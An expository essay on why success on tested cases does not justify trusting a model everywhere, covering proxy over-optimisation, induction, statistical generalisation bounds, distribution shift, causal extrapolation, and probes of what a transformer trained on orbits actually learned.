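# Inferring that a model is adequate everywhere from its success where it was tested, and the over-optimisation that follows

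## What does it mean to trust a model everywhere because it works somewhere?

A model is anything that yields predictions or scores, such as an equation, a computer simulation, a statistical fit, a trained neural network or a rule of thumb. People judge models by comparing predictions with outcomes, which they can do only for some cases, conditions or measures. These make up the model's tested region, and accurate prediction inside it is local success. Users generally want global adequacy, which means that the model is good enough for their purpose in every case where they will rely on it.

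Nobody can avoid inferring the one from the other. A model that people trusted only on cases whose outcomes they already knew would be of little use to them. The inference carries more weight, though, when someone goes on to choose by the model, as a plant manager does who runs the settings that a simulation rates most profitable. In full it has three steps:

1. The model predicted well on the tested cases.
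2. So it is adequate for the cases in which people will use it.
3. So they should choose the option it rates highest.

A model may forecast well enough across its whole range and still be a poor guide to choice, or be badly wrong about amounts and still rank the best option first. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make similar distinctions for benchmarks, the standard tests on which machine-learning researchers score and rank models. They separate four inferences from a test score, each with its own conditions: to new data of the same kind, to other tests, to the general task that the test stands for, and to a decision. A score supports a decision rule only if the rule reflects what the decision-maker values, treats subgroups fairly and does no harm to the wider system, and predictive accuracy alone establishes none of these. Following Kane, a theorist of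 educational testing, they compare the chain of inferences to a bridge, where the failure of one span may be enough to make the whole fail.

### The fertiliser example

Suppose that a field yields 10x − x² when the farmer applies a dose x of fertiliser. Yield rises by less and less as the dose increases, peaks at 25 when the dose is 5, and then falls. The farmer does not know this formula. An agronomist has measured the yield without error at many doses spread evenly between 0 and 2, and fits a straight line to the results by the standard method of least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. The line is 8x + 0.67.

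The line fits the tested doses well. It explains 99.6% of the variation in yield and is never off by more than 0.67. It would also pass a held-out test, in which the agronomist fits the line to some of the measurements and checks it against the rest, because the held-out doses also lie between 0 and 2.

The farmer can apply any dose up to 12 and now uses the line to choose the best one. The line keeps rising, so the farmer chooses 12, with a predicted yield of 96.7. The true yield there is −24, which represents a loss, since a field cannot produce less than nothing. If the farmer had searched only the tested doses, the choice would have been 2, with a predicted yield of 16.7 and a true yield of 16.

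The farmer wants yield, which is the true objective. The line's prediction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The gap between the true value of the best available choice and the true value of the choice made is the regret. A farmer who sets different limits on the search gets these results:

| Highest dose searched | Predicted yield | True yield | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 16 | 9 |
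| 5 | 40.7 | 25 | 0 |
| 8 | 64.7 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 80.7 | 0 | 25 |
| 12 | 96.7 | −24 | 49 |

Following the proxy helps up to a dose of 5, even though the farmer has left the tested region and the predictions are already far too high. Beyond 5 it hurts, and beyond 8 the farmer would have done better to stay with the tested doses. This is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective ends up lower than it would have with a weaker push.

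One fault is that the line is wrong outside its tested region, whether or not anyone searches for the best dose. If a farmer picked a dose between 0 and 12 at random, the line would overstate the yield by 36.7 on average.

The search makes matters worse, because it does not pick at random. It ends at the dose with the highest prediction, and there the line overstates the yield by 120.7, more than three times the average error. The same thing happens on a tiny scale within the tested doses. The line's errors between 0 and 2 average out to zero, yet at dose 2, where the search ends, the line is 0.67 too high, as large an error as it makes anywhere in that range. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, covers many failures of this family.)

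Luck is another source of error, but it is absent from the example because the data have no noise. In a real trial, weather and soil raise yields on some plots and lower them on others, so the option with the highest estimate tends to do worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

The tested doses contained enough information to make the right choice. The true gain from a little more fertiliser falls from 10 per unit at dose 0 to 6 per unit at dose 2, and three exact measurements are enough to determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², which would have shown the farmer a peak at dose 5. The straight line leaves out this curvature, but the resulting error between doses 0 and 2 is at most 0.67, so tests at those doses gave little sign of the problem.

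### Good fit and good advice

Agronomists have met the same problem in real fields. Cerrato and Blackmer (1990), in *Comparison of Models for Describing; Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Fertilizer*, fitted five common curves to maize yields from 12 combinations of site and year, each with ten rates of nitrogen. All five fitted equally well by R², the share of variation explained, and gave similar maximum yields. But at the same ratio of fertiliser price to maize price, the average recommended dose ranged from 128 to 379 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, depending on the curve. The quadratic, which was the most popular of the five and had the same shape as the invented field's true yield, tended to give doses that were too high.

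Curves that fit equally well can disagree threefold about the best dose because that dose depends on the slope of the yield curve, while measures of fit mostly reward getting the height right. The best dose is where one more kilogram of fertiliser stops paying for itself. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, illustrate this with a wheat yield curve from Broadbalk, a long-running English field experiment. They constructed one prediction that was wrong by 1.50 tonnes per hectare at every dose but had the right slope, and its recommended dose was exactly right. Another was wrong by only 0.24 tonnes but curved too gently, and its recommendation was 50 kilograms too high. They then trained six models on the Broadbalk data and found almost no relation between how accurately a model predicted yields and how profitable its advice was (a rank correlation of 0.09).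 Six models are too few for that correlation to mean much by itself, but the argument about slopes does not depend on it.

Wang and Yang also report that profit is nearly flat around the best dose. At normal prices, an error of 20 kilograms loses a median of 0.023 tonnes of grain per hectare. The same is true of the invented field, where a dose of 4 or 6 gives 24 and the best possible is 25. A model can therefore be slightly wrong about the best option and do little harm if the peak is broad.

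Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, examined whether a user who stays inside the tested region is safe. They used a simulated chemical plant that makes vinyl acetate. The simulation served as the truth, so they knew the most profitable settings. They varied the feeds by up to 30% and the reactor temperature by up to 10% around those settings and recorded the resulting chemical concentrations. They trained neural networks on these data, holding out 30% of the runs for checking. Then they had an optimiser search the same range of settings for the highest predicted profit.

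The models passed the usual checks. Hybrid models, which had the known chemistry and mass balances built in and used a network only for the reaction rates, predicted the held-out concentrations with an error of about 2% of the mean. Models with no built-in chemistry had an error of about 5%. Within each kind, twenty networks trained from different random starting points gave closely similar predictions, which an engineer would normally take as a good sign. But in the worst cases, the settings the models recommended lost the plant just over 30% of its best attainable profit with the hybrid models, and over 50% with the others.

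When Dake and colleagues fitted equations of the correct form to about 0.25% of the data, the recommended settings lost at most 1.28% of profit, even with 1% noise in the measurements. Networks trained directly on reaction rates, which plant operators would not normally have, also found the optimum. So the data were informative enough. The networks trained on concentrations had learned the rates less well, and small errors in the rates gave most of these models several profit peaks, whereas the plant has one. These errors probably reduced profit so much because the margin was thin. Profit at the optimum is 7.4% of revenue, so a 2% error in predicted output is worth about a quarter of the profit, and a business with wider margins might lose less. The losses are also worst cases from a simulation. But they occurred even though the optimiser never left the tested range, a restriction that had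 been enough in the fertiliser example to keep the prediction within 0.67 of the true value.

### Adequacy for a purpose

All of these models were good at something, and the trouble came from treating them as good in general. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defends a view that rules out this inference. On the adequacy-for-purpose view, evaluators should ask whether a model serves a stated use. The rival view judges a model by how accurately and completely it represents its target, with a perfect replica as the ideal. Parker points out that scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false in places, because it simplifies and idealises. A good match with observations therefore cannot show that the whole model is true, and people who think it does may trust the model's other results without warrant.

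Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in an instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and reaches the right answer. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. A model is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way, in those circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use, following a set procedure under normal working conditions, to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours.

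The straight line can be adequate in one instance without being adequate for that type of use. Suppose the farmer has 5 units of fertiliser in the shed and uses the line to choose a dose. The line implies using all 5, which happens to be the true optimum, so it is adequate in that instance. It is not adequate for choosing a dose from whatever is in the shed, because with 10 units the same reasoning leads to no crop at all. Someone who saw only the first harvest could easily think the line more reliable than it is. It is reliable for predicting yields to within 0.7 at doses up to 2.

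In these terms, a model is globally adequate if it is reliable in a type of use broad enough to include every case that will come up, and local success is evidence about a narrower type. Parker includes the user, the method and the circumstances in the type of use, along with the target and the goal. If that is right, looking up a prediction for a given option and searching all the options for the highest prediction are different types of use, because the methods differ. A record of accurate predictions is direct evidence about the first but only indirect evidence about the second, and the vinyl acetate models were reliable for the first but not the second.

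Katzav objected to the adequacy-for-purpose view, arguing that evaluators of climate models often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for predicting long-term change to a given accuracy, and should instead ask whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to check. More recently, *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard of evaluation when one group produces data and another uses them. This seems a fair worry about data sets prepared for unknown later users, but it applies less to someone like the farmer, who is about to make a known choice with a known model.

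Whether anyone can check a model's reliability for a type of use depends heavily on how often that use recurs. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, distinguish weather-like tasks, where forecasters issue hundreds or thousands of forecasts with the same system and compare each with what happened, from climate-like tasks, where the outcome arrives once, or long after the model has gone out of use. "Model-land" is their name for a hypothetical world in which modellers judge simulations against other simulations and know every imperfection of their models. They argue that spending time there encourages the belief that optimising a simulation always points to desirable paths in the real world. Their list of signs that a person may be living in model-land begins with trying to optimise anything about the future. They warn in particular against basing a decision on a model because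 it is the best available, since it may still be inadequate for that decision.

In climate-like tasks, experts have to judge whether a model that fits past data is adequate, and their judgement can greatly reduce the confidence placed in its results. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 assessment, the central 90% of the models' results covered a range of global temperatures for 2100. The panel's experts, some of whom had worked on those models, gave the real temperature only about a two-in-three chance of falling within that range.

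## When does success on tested cases justify trust in untested ones?

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles people to form expectations about things they have not observed. One of his examples was that people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread always has. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The expectation relies on a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this principle, because supposing that the course of nature changes involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from past experience already relies on it. Hume thought people draw such inferences from habit rather than reason, though he did not deny that the inferences tend to serve them well.

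If Hume is right, even a long record of accurate predictions implies nothing by itself about the next case. Some further assumption has to connect the two.

In the twentieth century Nelson Goodman showed that "unobserved cases resemble observed ones" is too vague an assumption to justify trust in untested cases. He called an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second that they will be blue. Future emeralds would resemble past ones either way, in being green or in being grue, so assuming resemblance gives no reason to prefer one prediction over the other.

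One objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He proposed that people should generalise with the terms they have often used to generalise before. This describes what people do fairly well, but it gives little reason to expect their predictions to come true.

Anyone who fits a curve to data has Goodman's problem. In the fertiliser example, the true yields at doses of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 9 and 16. The true curve, 10x − x², passes through these three points, and so does

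10x − x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for every value of c, because the added term is zero at all three doses. At a dose of 5 this curve gives 25 + 60c, which is 55 if c is 0.5 and −5 if c is −0.5. More measurements would rule out these particular curves, but adding one factor for each new dose produces others that fit just as well. The agronomist could have located the peak from exact measurements only by assuming that the yield follows a quadratic, and no measurement between 0 and 2 could have established that it still does so at 5. Real agronomists choose among a few plausible curves rather than infinitely many, but the five that Cerrato and Blackmer fitted to maize yields were enough to give very different doses.

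### Models of open systems

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) applied related arguments to computer models that governments were using for public decisions, such as whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. Modellers often described these models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because verification requires a closed system, in which every component has been established independently and is known to be correct. A groundwater model does not meet this condition, as a mathematical proof does, because it requires figures for how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Hydrologists usually measure this in a limited number of places and on a much smaller scale than the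 blocks into which the model divides the ground.

A model of this kind may reproduce the observed water levels and still be wrong. Different sets of assumptions can produce the same output, and two mistaken assumptions can cancel each other out in the available data. Small input errors may have no visible effect over the years on record but a large effect over the much longer periods that matter for nuclear waste. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the person at home revising does not prove that it is raining, since they may have decided to work despite good weather.

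They also criticised a practice that looks like a held-out test. Hydrologists would adjust a model's unknown inputs until it matched one part of the data, then compare it with the other part. The match was typically poor, so they adjusted the inputs again, which meant all the data had been used for fitting and none was left for a test.

Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of "validated" groundwater models with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Typically the modellers had either misunderstood how the system worked or failed to anticipate a change in conditions, and several had calibrated their models on records too short to cover the natural range of conditions. Five is a small sample, but the result is poor for models that had matched past data well.

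The logical part of the argument applies to every empirical claim, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it gives no reason to trust a groundwater model less than a theory of planetary motion. The reasons to trust it less are how poorly people know the inputs, how much tuning the model needed and how likely conditions are to change. Oreskes and colleagues allow that evidence can confirm a model to a degree, and that more numerous and more varied successes confirm it more. Parker, who shares their aim of curbing overconfidence, objects that even "confirmed" is too generous a word for a model as a whole, and prefers to ask whether it is adequate for a given purpose. Ecologists disagreed too. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others held that one can only ever show a model to be invalid.

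### What a held-out test guarantees

We can connect tested and untested cases, without claiming that the model is true, by assuming that both come from the same source by the same random process, like balls from an urn. Suppose someone draws 100 balls, putting each one back, and all of them are white. If every proportion of white balls seemed equally likely at the outset, the probability that the next ball is white is 101/102, or about 99%. A more general form of the assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order of the observations, past and future, makes no difference to their probability. Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's principle that the future resembles the past.

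For a model, the guarantee works as follows. Give each tested case a loss between 0 and 1. If predictions are simply right or wrong, the loss is 0 for a right one and 1 for a wrong one, and the average loss is the error rate. Let L be the model's true average loss over the whole source and L̂ its average loss in n tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

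P(|L̂ − L| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2n)

With n = 1,000 this gives 0.043, so 1,000 tests estimate the error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points. Seldin (2025) derives this result in *Machine Learning* for any loss between 0 and 1. The margin does not depend on whether the model is an equation, a neural network or a rule of thumb, whether it represents anything correctly, or how many untested cases there are. Quadrupling the number of tests halves the margin, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 18,400 tests.

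Hoeffding's bound often gives a wider margin of error than necessary. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that it is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. With 20 errors in 1,000 tests, the bound gives a range of 0 to 6.3% for the true error rate, while an exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes gives roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.

"95% confidence" also means less than many people think. Henderson reports the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between a procedure that is usually right and a conclusion that is credible on each occasion. Hoeffding's inequality establishes that testers who follow the procedure will be wrong at most one time in twenty, but a particular result may not deserve 95% belief, for instance when the tester has other grounds for thinking that the sample was lucky.

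Success on tested cases justifies trust in untested ones only under several conditions. The tested cases must be independent of one another, so a thousand scans from ten patients don't count as a thousand tests. New cases must come from the same source as the tested ones. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on Wall Street Journal articles and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy could change dramatically even though both are in English. Using the model must also not change the source. For example, if engineers reroute traffic because a model accurately predicts network congestion, its predictions stop being correct.

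The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Suppose someone wants to predict from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates, and considers every possible rule. Some rule will be right about every student in the sample, simply because it lists the correct answer for each ID number. If the sample covers at most half of the students, that rule will do no better than chance on the rest, and Seldin calculates that its overall error is at least 25% on average. A milder form of the problem arises when testers compare M models on the same data and keep the best. The margin then has to hold for all M models at once, so ln(2/0.05) becomes ln(2M/0.05). With 1,000 tests, it widens from 4.3 points for one model to 6.4 for 100 models and 9.4 for a million. These increases are modest, but M must include every model the testers tried.

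The guarantee covers only the average error across all cases. If 1% of cases belong to some subgroup, about 10 of the 1,000 tests will come from it, and with 10 tests the margin on the subgroup's error rate is 43 points. A model could be wrong about every case in the subgroup and still have an overall error of 1%.

A tester can sometimes justify trust in untested cases by picking the tested ones at random. If an auditor randomly picks 1,000 of last year's invoices and checks how well a model classified them, the result applies to all of last year's invoices, whatever they are like. But the auditor can't sample next year's invoices, so applying the result to them raises Hume's problem of induction again.

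### When the cases in use differ from the cases tested

Statisticians call a difference between the mix of cases in testing and the mix in use a distribution shift. Under a shift the guarantee weakens, and by how much depends on the size of the shift. Let p(x) be the share of tested cases that are of type x, q(x) the share in use, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on them, which again lies between 0 and 1. Then

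error in use = Σ q(x)ℓ(x) = Σ p(x)ℓ(x) + Σ (q(x) − p(x))ℓ(x)

The sum of p(x)ℓ(x) is the test error. The sum added to it is largest if the model is completely wrong on every type that has become more common and completely right on every type that has become rarer. In that case it equals the total variation distance, which is the total share of cases that has moved from some types to others. This gives

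error in use ≤ test error + total variation distance

A different bound uses the density ratio, q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common a type of case is in use than it was in testing. If the ratio is never more than C, then q(x)ℓ(x) is never more than C·p(x)ℓ(x), and adding up over all types gives

error in use ≤ C × test error

With a test error of 2% and C = 10, the error in use can therefore be as high as 20%. It reaches 20% if, for example, the model gets every patient of one type wrong and all others right, and that type makes up 2% of cases in testing and 20% in use.

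Which bound is more useful depends on the shift, as these examples with a test error of 2% show:

| Change from testing to use | Total variation distance | C | Limit from distance | Limit from ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare type grows from 2% to 20% of cases | 0.18 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Use is confined to one tenth of the tested cases | 0.90 | 10 | 92% | 20% |
| 1% of cases are of a type absent from testing | 0.01 | no limit | 3% | none |
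| All cases are of types absent from testing | 1 | no limit | none | none |

These bounds are worst cases. A shift towards easy cases lowers the error, and most shifts presumably do less harm than the bounds allow. But the formulas use the true test error rate, which may be higher than the measured one. If there are 20 errors in 1,000 tests, the measured rate is 2% but the true rate could be 3.1%, and with a C of 10 the bound would then be 31%.

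The last row of the table describes the farmer who tested doses between 0 and 2 and then applied 12. No amount of testing can bound the error on cases that the testing could never have included, even if the test error is zero.

Choosing the option that a model rates highest is itself an extreme shift. Suppose an engineer tests a model on settings drawn at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, then runs the plant only at the setting the model rates best. The density ratio C is 1,000, because that setting made up a thousandth of the testing but all of the use. A test error of 0.1% is therefore compatible with an error of 100% in use. The density-ratio bound would have given no reassurance about the simulated chemical plant that Dake and colleagues studied, even though their optimiser stayed inside the tested range.

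### What unlabelled cases can reveal

Using either bound requires knowing how large the shift is. People often have plenty of new cases but don't yet know the right answers for them. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked how much such unlabelled cases can reveal. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and intended for a new user.

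The simplest bound from Ben-David and colleagues consists of the test error, a term for the difference between the two sets of inputs, and a term for how far the right answers differ between them. The second term is twice the total variation distance, although *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a version that counts the distance only once. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without assuming something about the distributions, and that it includes differences between inputs that could not affect the model's accuracy.

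They replaced it with a narrower measure, which counts a difference only if it falls on a set of inputs about which two models of the type in question could disagree. To estimate it, an analyst mixes old and new inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier of the right type does no better than guessing, the measured divergence is close to zero. The resulting bound is

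error in use ≤ test error + ½d + s + λ

where d is the estimated divergence, s is an allowance for having only a sample of inputs, and λ is the error of the best single model of that type on the old cases plus its error on the new ones.

Hume's problem remains in the λ term. Suppose two groups of users receive exactly the same mix of email but disagree about whether 30% of it, mostly newsletters, is spam. The divergence is zero, but any single filter must be wrong about each disputed email for one group or the other. λ is therefore at least 0.30, and a filter with a 2% error for one group could have a 32% error for the other. This could not be detected from unlabelled email. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually requires some labelled cases from the new setting.

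The bound gives weak numerical guarantees. For a simple linear classifier with nine input variables and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each setting, s alone is about 57 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly two million cases from each. The bound is mainly useful for separating what a user can learn from new inputs alone from what requires observed outcomes. If a classifier can easily distinguish the new inputs from the old ones, that is a useful warning and easy to obtain, but failure to distinguish them does not mean the model is safe to use.

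### Extrapolating from a known mechanism

People routinely extrapolate beyond the cases they have tested, often successfully. Engineers build bridges longer than any before, and toxicologists use experiments on rats to judge which chemicals are dangerous to humans. They usually justify this by saying they understand the mechanism involved. If the same mechanism operates in the new case, what they learned from the old cases should carry over.

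The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the difficulty with this reasoning the extrapolator's circle. To infer from rat studies that a chemical causes cancer in humans, a toxicologist needs to know that rats and humans are alike in the ways that matter. But a toxicologist who already knew that much about the chemical's effects in humans would not need the rat studies.

Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers work out the whole chain of causes in the animal, then check in humans only the stages where the two species are likely to differ. If an early difference can affect the outcome only through later stages, it will show up there, so comparing a late stage can also cover much of what came before. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but has little such effect in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed it to people to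 see whether they developed cancer, but they could compare how the livers of the three species process it, and the human process looked more like the rats'. The strategy seems sound, but it depends on the toxin having no route to cancer that bypasses the stages the researchers compared.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who work on the mathematics of cause and effect, developed a more formal approach. The user draws a diagram of which variables affect which, and marks the places where the old and new populations may differ. Rules of calculation then determine whether the old results, together with observations of the new population, are enough to work out the effect there. Suppose that a treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones in a trial in one city, and that the only relevant difference in another city is the age of its patients. Then

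cure rate in new city = Σ (cure rate in trial at age z) × (share of age z in new city)

If 70% of the trial's patients are young, the treatment cures 51% of all patients in the trial. If 40% of patients in the other city are young, it will cure 42% of all patients there.

The right formula depends on the diagram. Suppose the cities differ in how well patients speak the local language, which varies with age but does not affect recovery. If the age mix is the same in both cities, the trial's result carries over unchanged, and adjusting for language would introduce an error. The trial data could look the same in both situations, so choosing the right formula requires knowing the causes. The formula also cannot supply missing data. If the trial included nobody over 80, there is no cure rate to put in for that age group. The same gap leaves the density ratio with no upper limit.

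The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that people usually have the knowledge such methods require. Oreskes and colleagues quote her description of a model as "a work of fiction", in which some properties are real and others "merely properties of convenience". Unless people know which properties are real, they can't tell which parts of the model will hold elsewhere. Cartwright also argues that causes produce their usual effects only with the right supporting factors, which are often local and easy to overlook. For example, a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that advised mothers on feeding their children appeared to work well, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so advice to mothers could not change much.

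This does not refute Pearl and Bareinboim. If the planners had included control over food in their diagram and marked it as a difference, the calculation would have shown that the Indian result did not carry over as it stood. But no method of calculation can supply a variable that the user has not thought to include. How far one agrees with Cartwright therefore depends on how often one expects important factors to be missing, which seems much more likely in social policy than in, say, mechanics.

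### Neptune and Mercury

Astronomers extrapolated twice in the nineteenth century from Newton's theory of gravity, which was then as well tested as any theory in history. In the 1840s Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was straying from its predicted path. Some astronomers, including Britain's Astronomer Royal George Airy, suspected that Newton's law changed at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed that the law still held and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched near Le Verrier's predicted position and found Neptune within a degree of it.

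The statistical bounds above could not have supported this prediction. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, while Uranus, the most distant planet on which anyone had tested Newton's law, is about 19 times as far. Halley's comet travels out to about 35 times the Earth's distance, and in 1759 and 1835 it had returned close to the dates that astronomers calculated from the law. Those returns were a reason to trust the law at Neptune's distance, but two returns of one comet are far too few tests for a useful statistical guarantee.

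Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, uses probability theory to reconstruct why the planet was credible before anyone saw it. The calculation compares the hypothesis that Uranus's deviations were measurement errors with the hypothesis that an unseen planet caused them. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observations, is

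B = e^(½ · r/(1 + r) · z²) / √(1 + r)

Here z measures how closely the deviations match the pattern a planet would cause, and r measures how widely the planet's possible influence ranges relative to measurement errors. Dividing by √(1 + r) penalises the planetary hypothesis for its flexibility. If z is 5 and r is 100, the observations favour a planet by about 24,000 to 1. According to Jaynes, the real deviations made a new planet virtually certain.

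But both hypotheses assume Newton's law, so the calculation has no bearing on Airy's suspicion. The strongest evidence against his suspicion came when astronomers used a telescope to find a planet where the law implied it should be.

The other extrapolation was inward, to Mercury. The point of Mercury's elliptical orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves round. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but astronomers observed about 43 arcseconds more. Le Verrier, who reported the excess in 1859, reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for the supposed planet, called Vulcan, and did not find it. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable quantities.

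Costa also quantifies this comparison. Before the failed searches, Newton's theory with a Vulcan of unknown size fits the observations moderately well. Once the searches are counted as evidence that any such planet has little pull, general relativity comes out ahead by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷. The exact figure means little because it depends heavily on the assumed precision of the searches. If they were half as precise as Costa assumes, the factor falls to about two million, which is still overwhelming.

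Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Neptune and Mercury, and he had the same grounds for trusting Newton's law of gravitation. Astronomers could tell the cases apart because each hypothetical planet had consequences they could check without relying on the deviations that had suggested it. This supports Steel's advice to check the new setting directly at the points where it may differ. The Mercury case also shows a limit of causal diagrams, since nobody in 1859 knew enough to mark closeness to the Sun as a relevant difference. Cartwright's caution applies better to Mercury than to Neptune, where the law held very well even though astronomers had tested it mostly nearer the Sun.

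General relativity explains why the extrapolation worked in one direction and failed in the other. The extra movement per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the average size of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. The effect is larger for smaller orbits, and planets close to the Sun also complete more orbits per century. For Mercury the total comes to 43 arcseconds per century and for Uranus to about 0.002, which no astronomer of the time could have detected. Newton's law was therefore slightly wrong in the tested region as well, but there the error was too small to notice. Even at Mercury it was small enough that the law remained adequate for most purposes.

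## Can a model predict well and still be wrong about how things work?

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions well, but they applied only to orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses as well as tides, falling objects and the pull between planets. Either is enough to predict where Mars will be next month. But Le Verrier could not have found Neptune from Kepler's rules, because they don't include the pull between planets.

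Good predictions therefore don't reveal how a model arrives at them, and this matters as soon as someone uses the model for a new task. It is hard to find out how a neural network makes its predictions, because it consists of millions of unlabelled numbers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary orbits to investigate this.

### A network trained on orbits

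Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

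Next they adapted the network to a new task with only a few examples and examined how it generalised. A few examples are compatible with many rules, as Goodman showed, so every learning method has to favour some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour rules that depend on the quantities in Newton's laws. These are the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state.

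The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

1. The experimenters invent 100 small tasks. In each one, the right answer is a weighted sum of the quantities in the state, with randomly drawn weights.
2. For each task they take a fresh copy of the network and fine-tune it on 100 solved examples, which means that they continue its training so that its parameters adjust to the task.
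3. They run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. For many pairs of inputs, they measure how far apart the copies' answers are on average.
5. They compare these distances with those from an "oracle", a simple model that learns the same tasks but receives the true state as its input.

If the network generalises by state, each copy should give nearly the same answer to two inputs with nearly the same state, and usually different answers to two inputs with different states. The oracle behaves this way. The network mostly did not, and often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

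A more direct test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle.

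Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are fairly weak evidence for this, because a formula search applied to poor predictions will partly fit their errors, which vary from sample to sample. The oracle also had an easier task, since it received the masses and distances directly while the network had to work them out from positions. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the formulas. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly but was bad at predicting the force that produces them, even after training on thousands of examples.

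An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks may instead learn little more than they need for prediction. A transformer trained on records of games proposed a legal next move 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues scored how consistently fine-tuned copies gave the same answer for the same state, here the position on the board, and different answers for different states. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The boards that the trained network failed to tell apart tended to have the same legal next moves. This makes sense because the training rewarded only the prediction of moves, and tracking anything else about the board would have helped little with that. Similarly, the straight line in the fertiliser example left out curvature that hardly affected the fit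 at the tested doses.

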